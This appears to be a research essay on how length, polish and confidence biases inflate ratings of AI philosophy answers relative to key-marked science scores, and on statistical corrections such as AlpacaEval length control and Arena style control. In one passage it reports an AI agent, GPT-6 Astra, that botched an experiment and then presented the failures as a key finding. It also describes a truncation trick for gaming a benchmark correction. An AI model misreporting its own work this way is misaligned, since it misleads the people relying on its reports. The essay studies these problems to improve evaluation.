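In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read both pieces of advice, with the sources named, chose the AI less often than people who read only the dilemma and said whom they would rather ask. The trend was the opposite for the other dilemmas. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah gave clear directions in those four, while GPT-4 was more abstract. People may have liked the decisive tone, but someone who asks what to do about unattended beach gear has good reason to prefer a definite answer.

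All the models in these moral studies are from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. We can't infer from the results how people would rate a current model such as Claude Fable 5.2. If its moral reasoning is much better than GPT-4's, people could prefer its answers by a wider margin without being biased.

### Imitations of Daniel Dennett

*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, with David Schwitzgebel, tested whether experts could tell a philosopher's answers from an AI's imitations. They trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of five, the other four being GPT-3's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the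 time.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the right answer 51% of the time, and people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research with language models, calls the experts' performance less robust than anticipated.

The experiment would not measure length, fluency or confidence bias even if the five answers were the same length, because nobody rated how good they were. An expert who chose an imitation thought it sounded like Dennett, but may still have thought it was one of his weaker answers. Differences in length could also invalidate the test, since if Dennett's answer were always the longest, anyone who noticed the pattern could identify it every time without reading the answers.

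The result is still a reason for caution about ratings. GPT-3 reasoned poorly by today's standards, yet people who knew Dennett's work well mistook one of its answers for his about half the time. Some of those answers may have repeated Dennett's own arguments, since the model had learned from his books. But the familiar vocabulary and style probably helped too, and a rater who recognizes a respected philosopher's style may assume that the text contains a good argument.

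### The AI Philosophy Competition

The organizers of the first AI Philosophy Competition plan to announce its results at the end of January 2027, which should provide more evidence about expert opinion. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. An AI had to write most of each essay, though humans could give some guidance. The judges are professional philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, the editor who received about a dozen apparently AI-written papers.

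In *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Brian Leiter calls the judges good but says they lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. Success in those areas might not carry over to ethics or the history of philosophy.

The judges know that every essay is mostly AI-written, and they have no human essays to compare them with, so the ranking will not show whether polish or length earns an essay more credit than its reasoning deserves. Each entrant also had to explain how they produced their essay, and these reports may be more useful. It would be informative if the winners turned out to have spent most of their effort on making the AI cut material.

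## How the biases distort a comparison between philosophy and science

If length, polish or confidence raises the scores of philosophical answers but not scientific ones, AI's progress in philosophy will look faster than it is. The size of this distortion depends on how well answer keys keep these qualities from affecting the science scores and how much the philosophical answers being compared differ in them.

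### What gets past an answer key

A marker with an answer key checks only whether the final result matches, so prose can change the score only by changing which result the marker finds or accepts. For example, if an answer ends with "5.2, or perhaps 5.4", the marker must decide which number counts.

A judge model will sometimes make mistakes when it checks an answer against a key. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how often this happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, none of them multiple choice. Ten judge models then marked each answer, given the question and the key. The study varied the length of the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 versions of the judge. These were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst was right 92.7% of the time. More reasoning made no difference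 to their accuracy.

The length of the prompt hardly affected accuracy either, but it changed the kind of mistake. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer. With a long and detailed prompt, the figure was 52.4%. If a judge model errs on a share e of the answers, and a share a of those errors are wrong acceptances, then the score it reports is too high by

e × a − e × (1 − a) = e(2a − 1).

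At an error rate of 3.5%, this is 2.2 percentage points for the minimal prompt and 0.2 for the detailed one. So a judge model with an answer key can inflate a science score, but probably not by much.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not vary the style of the answers, so we don't know whether style caused any of these errors. They counted a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed on it, and settled only the other 47 cases by hand, so they would have missed a style that misled nearly every judge model. Lee and colleagues did find that hedging can lead a judge model to reject correct answers even when it has the answer key.

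Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem in their physics benchmark by asking for numbers, but their answer key was still sometimes wrong. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the questions and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra was right in every one of these cases. Disagreement with Astra prompted these checks, so any mistake that Astra shared with the key would probably have survived. Two prompts also left a convention unspecified, so the key now allows for each convention that the agents chose. Another question, which asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve, was hard to make numerical, and no agent solved it.

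None of this obviously favours long or confident answers. A clear derivation might help an expert find a mistake in the answer key, but only if the key contains one. Length even hurt in one case, where Claude Opus 5.5 kept reaching its output limit and never returned a valid answer, although it solved the same problem in a separate run without web access.

### How longer answers can hide a lag

Suppose a company releases a new model, and philosophy and science scores both run from 0 to 100. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The new model's philosophical merit is 2 points higher than the old model's, and its scientific accuracy is 10 points higher, so progress in philosophy lags by 8 points. But its philosophical answers are twice as long, and raters add 5 points for each doubling of length. The philosophy score therefore rises by 7 points, and the lag seems to be only 3.

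In general,

apparent lag = ΔS − ΔM − b × log₂(new length / old length),

where ΔS is the rise in scientific accuracy, ΔM is the rise in philosophical merit, and b is the effect of each doubling on the score. If b is 5, the lag disappears completely once the new answers are about three times as long as the old ones. Changes in polish or assertiveness would add similar terms.

Greater length can also lower scores, and several judge models from 2026 do penalize padding. If each doubling of length lowers the score by 5 points, the philosophy score falls by 3 points even though the reasoning has improved, and philosophy appears to lag science by 13 points.

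Win rates can make the distortion look larger. Suppose the new model's answer outscores the old model's by the average difference plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the effect of doubling the length of the answers.

| Effect of each doubling | Change in philosophy score | Apparent lag | New model's win rate in philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 8 | 58% |
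| +5 points | +7 | 3 | 76% |
| −5 points | −3 | 13 | 38% |

The new model reasons slightly better in all three rows, yet it wins about three quarters of the comparisons in one and loses most of them in another.

Even without any bias, subtracting a change in ratings from a change in accuracy is questionable. Two points on a rubric and two percentage points of correct answers aren't the same amount of progress, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. A test with an answer key also has a maximum score. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the physics problems, so its successor can gain at most 2 percentage points on them, however much better it is. This limit would make philosophy scores appear to catch up even if prose style had no effect on the ratings.

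### When the bias cancels

A bias that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect a ranking. If two models write 400-word essays in the same chatbot style, a rater who likes such essays will overrate both equally. This assumes that style affects good and bad answers equally, which was not true of length for the trainee teachers.

The bias does not cancel out when the styles differ, as they often do between generations of models. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, training more than doubled the average length of answers. At the invented rate of 5 points per doubling, that alone would add 6 points. The same judge also has to score both models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding and Claude Sonnet 5.5 penalizes it, so if the first had scored the old model and the second the new one, the change of judge could look like a change in the models.

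Comparisons between AI and humans have the same problem. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's moral explanations were 25% longer than the students'. At 5 points per doubling of length, that would add 1.6 points to their score. Polish could raise the score further, while a rater's suspicion that a text is AI-written could lower it.

A comparison between subjects needs more care, because prose has little effect on the science score. Suppose the old and new models write philosophy at the same length and in the same style. The *rise* in the philosophy score is then unbiased, at least if the simple additive model holds, and can be compared with the rise in science. But the *level* may still be biased. If a model scores 70 in philosophy and 90 in science, its 70 might include 10 points for length, with no similar boost to its science score.

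### Do judges rely more on style when they can't check the answer?

We might expect style to influence judges more when correctness is hard to check, because they must rely on something else to choose an answer. The evidence partly supports this.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. One question was about Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. One model gave a reward of 4.48 to the correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised the reward to 4.66.

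For the full test, Liu and colleagues produced each answer in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with markdown. The table shows how often Skywork-Reward, the best reward model overall, scored the right answer higher. An answer has the richer style if it is more detailed than the other or has markdown that the other lacks.

| Type of question | Right answer in richer style | Same style | Wrong answer in richer style |
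|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Harmful requests | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

The maths and code questions have answer keys, which Liu and colleagues used to sort right answers from wrong ones. But the reward model didn't have the keys, and style strongly affected its scores. So a key protects a score from style only if the marker uses it, and a scientific answer rated without its key is about as exposed to style bias as a philosophical one.

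Style hardly mattered for the harmful requests, where the correct answer was a refusal. A reward model can recognize a refusal however it is written, so this result fits the idea that judges rely on style when they can't tell which answer is better. The results for code may also support this idea. The reward model did little better than guessing when the styles matched, and style moved its accuracy by 45 points when they differed, even though the formatted code answers were only about a third longer than the concise ones. In chat, style moved accuracy by 61 points, but the formatted answers were more than ten times as long as the concise ones.

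But the types of question differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Not every model favored the richer style, either. Liu and colleagues also tested SOLAR, a small language model, as a reward model. In chat, it rated the right answer higher 80.3% of the time when the *wrong* one had the richer style and 72.9% when the right one did. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

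Another approach is to remove the errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. It excludes texts that had factual inconsistencies, ignored the prompt, or were too ungrammatical to understand easily. Trained annotators scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. Four reward models that output only a number picked the text with the higher human score 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 judge models did so 53.9% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Reward models can reach 95% on tests that involve safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

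Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring did better, though some only slightly. One got 81.8% of the English pairs right, while two others got 56.8% and 62.5%.

These results suggest that many reward models and judge models are much better at detecting errors than at judging quality once the errors are gone. They don't show that the models then rely on surface features, because a judge model that couldn't tell which poem was better would also be right about half the time. Style is also part of a poem's merit, so preferring good style in a poem isn't fluency bias. The benchmark doesn't rule out an effect of length either. The researchers excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts still varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

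It's hard to say how far this applies to philosophy. There is no answer key for philosophical arguments, but unlike poems, they can contain invalid steps, and a competent judge should be able to find some of them.

### Science without a key, philosophy with one

So far, this section has compared philosophy that people rate with science that they mark using an answer key. One objection is that readers also judge a lot of scientific work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that the official judges of the 2025 International Math Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. The article also suggests more such tests, such as whether an AI can win a best paper award at a machine learning conference.

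Scientists also have to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can identify the proposals for AI safety experiments that experienced researchers prefer. Its 92 comparisons have no answer key, so the researchers' preferences serve as the standard, much as expert ratings do for philosophical critiques in LMCA.

Chandra and colleagues do not equate their benchmark with physics as a whole. They call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Before that stage, somebody has to find a good question and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, agents are worse at this earlier work and, when asked for new problems, focus too much on details that people may find uninteresting. This is an impression, not a measurement. If it is right, a study that compares physics marked against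 an answer key with open-ended philosophy would be comparing the part of physics that suits AI best with the kind of philosophy that suits it least. Some of the resulting gap would come from the type of task rather than the subject.

Epoch AI hand-graded six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt at each task, with about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then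 presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only a polished summary might well have believed that finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The hand-grading may have picked up a real difference in judgment that the benchmarks miss, or the graders may have liked Claude's way of presenting its work. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, and the same problem applies to philosophy ratings.

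The objection is correct about science, but it doesn't make it safe to compare philosophy ratings with key-marked science scores. It is a reason to compare rated philosophy with rated science instead. In the invented example, suppose people rated the science answers too, and that these answers rose by 10 points in merit and also doubled in length. The science score would rise by 15 points and the philosophy score by 7, and the 8-point gap would match the true difference in improvement. This works only if length affects ratings equally in both subjects, which nobody has established.

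One could also raise the opposite objection, that some philosophical questions, such as those in DTBench, do have answer keys. In Newcomb's problem, an example from decision theory, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both, but the question of what a particular theory recommends in a particular version of the problem can have a right answer, even if nobody knows which theory is true.

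Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the DTBench questions, and a second expert independently checked every answer. According to Epoch AI, guessing would score 40%. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, which is about 97% of the way from guessing to a perfect score and comparable to the best results in physics.

Cooper and colleagues also developed a way to test philosophical reasoning without an answer key or a reader to grade the answers. Their ACCoRD benchmark checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, it asks one copy of a model how probable a claim A is, and another copy how probable it is that A and B are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, whether or not A is true, so a program can check the answers by comparing the two numbers. A model can't raise its score by writing better prose, though it could be consistent and still be wrong.

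In August 2026, the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling on both ACCoRD and LMCA. Inflated ratings of the models' prose can't explain this pattern, because none of the three tests scores their prose. The pattern suggests that models struggle more with questions that have no agreed method for settling them than with philosophy as such. But decision theory with fixed assumptions is close to mathematics, so DTBench is weak evidence of how well models reason about ethics or free will.

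### Measuring the inflation with a hidden key

None of these studies measures how much prose inflates AI's philosophy scores relative to its science scores. Researchers could estimate this by asking raters to judge written answers to scientific questions without an answer key, as they would judge philosophy. They could then mark the same answers with the key and compare the two sets of scores.

The axion problem would suit this well. An agent could explain the general solution in prose and then calculate the two numbers. Raters would see only the explanation, while a program checked the numbers. Problems that take an expert a day are useful because raters can't quickly work out the answers. The experiment would also need enough wrong answers. With web access, the five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested solved 177 problems out of a possible 250, but only one of the 73 failures was GPT-6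 Astra's.

In an invented example, raters who can't see the answer key give right answers 80 points on average and wrong answers 50. The old model is right half the time, so its average rating is 65. The new model is right 60% of the time, so we would expect its average to be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. If its average is 73, 5 of the 8 points it gained do not come from being right more often.

Those 5 points aren't necessarily bias. The new model might explain its right answers more clearly, or reason well for nine steps and go wrong at the tenth, and a rubric could reasonably give credit for either. To find out, researchers would need a short and a long version of each answer with the same reasoning. Some raters would score them with the key and a worked solution, and others without. The effect of hiding the key would be

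(long − short, key hidden) − (long − short, key visible).

If the long versions gain 5 points when the key is hidden and 1 point when it is visible, hiding the key accounts for 4 of the 5 points. The same experiment could measure the other two biases by using assertive and hedged versions, or plain and formatted ones. It would also answer the question left open by the comparison between chat, maths and code, because the judges would see the same answers with and without a means of checking them. Researchers could then use the estimates to help correct philosophy scores statistically.

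But the size of the effect in physics might be a poor guide to its size in philosophy. A physicist without an answer key can still check the units or see whether a formula gives a sensible result in a simple case. A philosopher can look for invalid steps and counterexamples, but these checks may be more or less effective than the physicist's at limiting the influence of fluent prose.

Questions like those in DTBench would be closer to the target, because they would measure the biases on philosophical text with philosophers as raters. The philosophers could rate short essays that each defend an answer to a decision theory problem, without being told which answer is correct. Claude Fable 5 makes too few mistakes to supply the wrong answers, so these would have to come from weaker models, or from strong ones instructed to defend a mistake. There would still be some doubt about whether the results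 apply to contested questions, because a rater who knows that a decision theory problem has a correct answer may try to work it out, whereas one who reads an essay on free will may not think there is anything to check.

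## Correcting scores statistically

To correct ratings for length, researchers have to estimate how much length affects them, which might be 5 points for each doubling. They usually estimate this from the ratings themselves with a regression. They write a formula that predicts ratings from several terms, such as one for the model that wrote the answer and one for the answer's length, and find the number for each term that brings the predictions closest to the actual ratings. They can then calculate what the formula would predict if the lengths had been equal.

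Scores can be corrected for length statistically because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons on questions where its answer is about as long as its rival's, and 69% on questions where its answer is much longer. If the two groups of questions don't differ in any other way, the extra 14 points come from length, and 55% is the fairer figure. Most problems with statistical correction come from the assumption that the groups are otherwise alike.

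### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions of the kind that people give to chatbots. The model being tested and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction. A judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. Their formula for the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

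P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside the brackets are three terms:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general ability between the two models, as this judge model sees it.
- The length term compares the lengths of the two answers, z_m and z_b. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The tanh function squeezes the result to between −1 and 1, so that each further stretch of text matters less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this pair of models.
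- The instruction term allows for the fact that some tasks suit the baseline better than others. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

After fitting the formula, the researchers set the difference in length to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears:

corrected win rate = 100 × the average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

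In an invented example, the ability difference is 0.2, the instruction term is zero, and φ is 0.8. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.6. The raw probability of a win is logistic(0.8), or 69%, and the corrected probability is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Doubling the length difference would raise the length term only to 0.77.

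The correction made it much harder for a model to raise its AlpacaEval score by writing more. The researchers told several models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates with those for their ordinary answers. The table shows these win rates before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
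|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote ordinary answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Correcting for length nearly doubled its win rate and moved it up 20 places in the ranking.

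Concise answers still did worse after the correction. The win rates don't show whether the formula failed to remove some of the length bias or the models left out something useful when they kept their answers short.

The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers treated the site's ranking as a "silver standard" because its voters may also be biased.

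The researchers also found a way to cheat the correction. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leave only its best answers at full length. The truncated answers lose, but the regression attributes their losses to length, so it predicts that the model would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that failures would be attributed to a lack of ability where possible, and the corrected figure fell to 12.2%.

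The same mistake can happen without cheating, though nobody is likely to submit one-word philosophy essays to exploit it. The truncated answers were short and bad, and the regression attributed the effect of their badness to their length. When answers are long and good, it can make the opposite mistake.

### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena's scores come from a standard method for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains. Each AI model has a strength β, and the probability that model A beats model B is logistic(β_A − β_B). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site, added terms for four features of style: length, headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, the formula uses

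(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

rescaled so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02).

Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249. An advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so without a length term, the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length.

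These are the overall ranks of some of the models in August 2024, with ties allowed:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After correction, four models that had tied for sixth place ranked between fourth and eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus ranked 8th, 10th or 14th depending on which features LMSYS controlled for, so there is no single corrected ranking. LMSYS also warned that length may correlate with quality. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write more and get more right.

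Style control has since become routine. Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that now runs the site, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the independent benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference, lists the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for length and formatting, and for how long each answer took to load.

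Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company went back to uncorrected scores as the default for its search ranking, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. If an estimate of style's effect in chat doesn't carry over to web search, there is little reason to trust it for essays on free will.

In May 2026, Arena began including votes from battles that start partway through a conversation, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. The regression now has a term for each bias. Correcting for position is fairly safe because position, unlike length, can't make an answer better.

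### Calibrating reward models

A reward model gives each answer a number, so there is no need to start from wins and losses. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that this number is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they average the rewards of all the answers of about that length. For two answers, the corrected difference in reward is

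(reward 1 − reward 2) − (average reward near length 1 − average reward near length 2).

Suppose a 400-word critique gets a reward of 3.0 and a 150-word critique gets 2.6. If critiques of about 400 words average 2.9 and those of about 150 words average 2.1, the corrected difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The short critique now ranks higher because it beats the average for its length by more than the long one does.

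The simple average depends on what counts as "about that length". A narrow band contains few answers, and a wide one mixes answers that differ too much. Huang and colleagues therefore also used a method that fits a line through nearby points, giving the closest ones the most weight. They tested both methods on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Across 33 reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.93 points with simple averaging and 3.11 with the weighted method. The weighted method's effect on individual models ranged from a gain of 9.22 points to a loss of 1.02. A common but cruder correction, which subtracts a fixed amount per character, raised accuracy by an average of 2.18 points.

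The method needs no new training and can correct 300,000 rewards in 30 seconds on one processor. But it works only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Huang and colleagues state this assumption, and their results suggest that it was close enough to true on RewardBench.

The assumption looks false for the philosophical critiques in LMCA. The long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a perfect reward model would give them high rewards. Local averaging would treat this as bias and subtract it, which would make the model worse.

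### Separating graders from items

A low score can come from a weak answer, a harsh grader, or a grader who dislikes one particular kind of answer. Magda Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression that estimates these separately. (This is a different Dubois from the one who worked on AlpacaEval.) In simplified form,

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect,

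where a grader is a person or a judge model, and an item is a question that several AI models have answered. The formula first predicts a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points then turn this into a score from 1 to 10. This avoids assuming that the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 9 to 10.

The same idea applies to critiques. In this invented example, three graders score two of them out of 10:

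| Grader | Critique 1 | Critique 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 8 | 6 |
| Judge model A | 6 | 4 |
| Judge model B | 8 | 3 |

Judge model A gives both critiques 2 points less than the philosopher does. This is a grader effect, and it doesn't change which critique scores higher. All three graders score critique 1 higher, which suggests an item effect. Judge model B gives critique 1 the same score as the philosopher does but scores critique 2 much lower. If B did this every time it scored critique 2, it would be a grader-by-item effect, perhaps because critique 2 uses modal logic, but a single low score could be noise.

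Ordinary measures of agreement mix differences in how harsh graders are overall with disagreement about particular texts. In one example in *Skewed Score*, the graders seemed to agree less than they would by chance, but agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's general harshness or leniency. The graders had mostly been using different parts of the scale. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judge models.

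This could help with LMCA. In Cooper and colleagues' figures for the distance between two raters, a constant difference in strictness would count as disagreement, and the regression could show how much of the distance comes from such differences. It couldn't help much with the critiques that only one person has rated, which are more than half of the 2026 release. A low score on one of these might mean that the critique is weak or that the rater dislikes critiques of its type.

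The framework can also estimate a separate length effect for each grader. The formula has no term for the quality of each answer, so a positive effect doesn't establish a preference for longer answers "irrespective of their intrinsic quality", although Magda Dubois and colleagues write that it does. Comparing graders on the same pairs of answers is more informative. If length raises a judge model's chance of choosing an answer more than it raises a philosopher's, the answers' quality can't fully explain the difference, because both graders saw the same answers. Either the judge model has a stronger length bias, or it gives credit for good points in long answers that the philosopher misses.

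### When the correction removes merit

In philosophy, the extra words may contain the best part of the answer. In the earlier example, a rater scored the short objection to hedonism 0.55, the padded version 0.65, and the version extended to answer a reply 0.80. If the rubric doesn't penalize padding, length bias from the 250 extra words raised the score of each longer version by 0.10, so the fair scores were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.70.

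Suppose researchers don't know this and estimate the effect of length from a collection of short and long critiques. In the first case, all the long critiques are padded. They score 0.10 more than the short ones on average, so the researchers correctly subtract 0.10 from each long critique.

In the second case, all the long critiques answer a reply. They score 0.25 higher than the short ones, and a regression on length attributes the whole difference to length.

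| Long critiques in the collection | Estimated length effect | Corrected score of padded version | Corrected score of extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All padded | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All extended | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The second case shows what statisticians call over-adjustment. The extended version ends up with the same score as the short one, as if answering the reply were worth nothing. A padded critique scored later would get 0.40, less than a short critique with the same reasoning. A collection with equal numbers of padded and extended critiques would give an estimate of 0.175, which would take 0.075 too much off every long critique.

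Correcting a win rate for length can also remove credit for better content. In the earlier example, the correction reduced the win rate from 69% to 55% by removing a length term of 0.6. If 0.4 of that term came from answering objections, only the other 0.2 should be removed, and the fair win rate would be logistic(0.6), or 65%.

This could distort a comparison with science. Suppose a new model has learned to anticipate objections, so its critiques resemble the extended version while the old model's resemble the short one. Suppose also that its philosophical merit has risen by 15 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but the raw scores show a rise of 25 and the corrected scores show none. If science scores rose by 15 points over the same period, the raw scores would suggest that philosophy was improving faster than science, and the corrected scores would suggest that it wasn't improving at all.

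Reporting both the raw and corrected gains gives a range that contains the true gain in this example, but it wouldn't if the judge model penalized length. If 250 extra words *lowered* a score by 0.05, the extended version would get 0.65, a raw gain of 0.10 over the short one. The corrected gain would still be zero, and the true gain of 0.15 would be larger than both. Several judge models from 2026 do mark padding down, so this could happen.

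In principle, the remedy is to add a term for merit to the regression, just as adding length to LMSYS's regression reduced the coefficient for lists. With an answer key, researchers can record whether each answer is right. In philosophy, the scores themselves are supposed to measure merit, so there is usually no independent measure of it to add. A more promising approach is to estimate the effect of length by comparing scores for versions of the same argument with different lengths, provided the rewriting doesn't change the reasoning.

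### Counting polish and confidence

A program can count words and headings exactly, but it can't measure polish directly. It could measure the average length of words and sentences, which would at least separate "Bruno's life went worse for him" from "Bruno's flourishing suffers constitutive diminution". But it would also mark "supervenience" as needlessly difficult even when a philosopher of mind uses it correctly.

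LMArena's attempt to control for tone shows the difficulty of correcting scores statistically. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort chatbots' responses into five categories from very negative to very positive. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative tone, both small next to 0.238 for length. Adding tone and emojis to the regression still moved some models noticeably. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

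These categories would suit philosophy badly. Arena's instructions count "mildly critical" text as negative in tone, and that description fits nearly every critique in LMCA. The instructions also tell the labelling model to ignore the conversation's content, but it isn't obvious how to judge whether an objection's tone is critical without considering its content. The effect of tone also depends on the request. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

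None of the categories measures confidence. A program could count hedges, but if it counted the "usually" in "lying is usually wrong" along with an empty "I think", the regression would again over-adjust by correcting for careful qualification too.

Labelling mistakes also make the correction too weak. Suppose a rater scores assertive versions 0.20 higher than hedged ones with the same reasoning, half the texts are assertive and half are hedged, and the labelling model mislabels 20% of each kind. The group labelled "assertive" is then 80% assertive and the group labelled "hedged" is 20% assertive, so the measured gap is only 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. Subtracting it would leave 0.08 of the bias. In practice, the labels would probably also be wrong more often for some kinds of argument than others, and it would be hard to know whether the correction was too small or too large.

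### What agreement with the crowd shows

The best-known evidence for length control is that it raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.98. But when Yann Dubois and colleagues made this comparison, Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking was not corrected for length. LMSYS later found that longer answers tended to win more of its votes. The correction probably improved agreement because GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers even more than the voters did. The corrected scores are useful to a company that wants to know what the public will like, but they could still reflect the voters' own preference for length.

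The correlation is also less impressive than it looks. The models on AlpacaEval included Alpaca 7B, with a raw win rate of 2.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo, at 50%, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. The uncorrected benchmark already had a correlation of 0.94, and with only 38 models, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). A high correlation between rankings of whole models is also little evidence that the correction is right for a particular essay.

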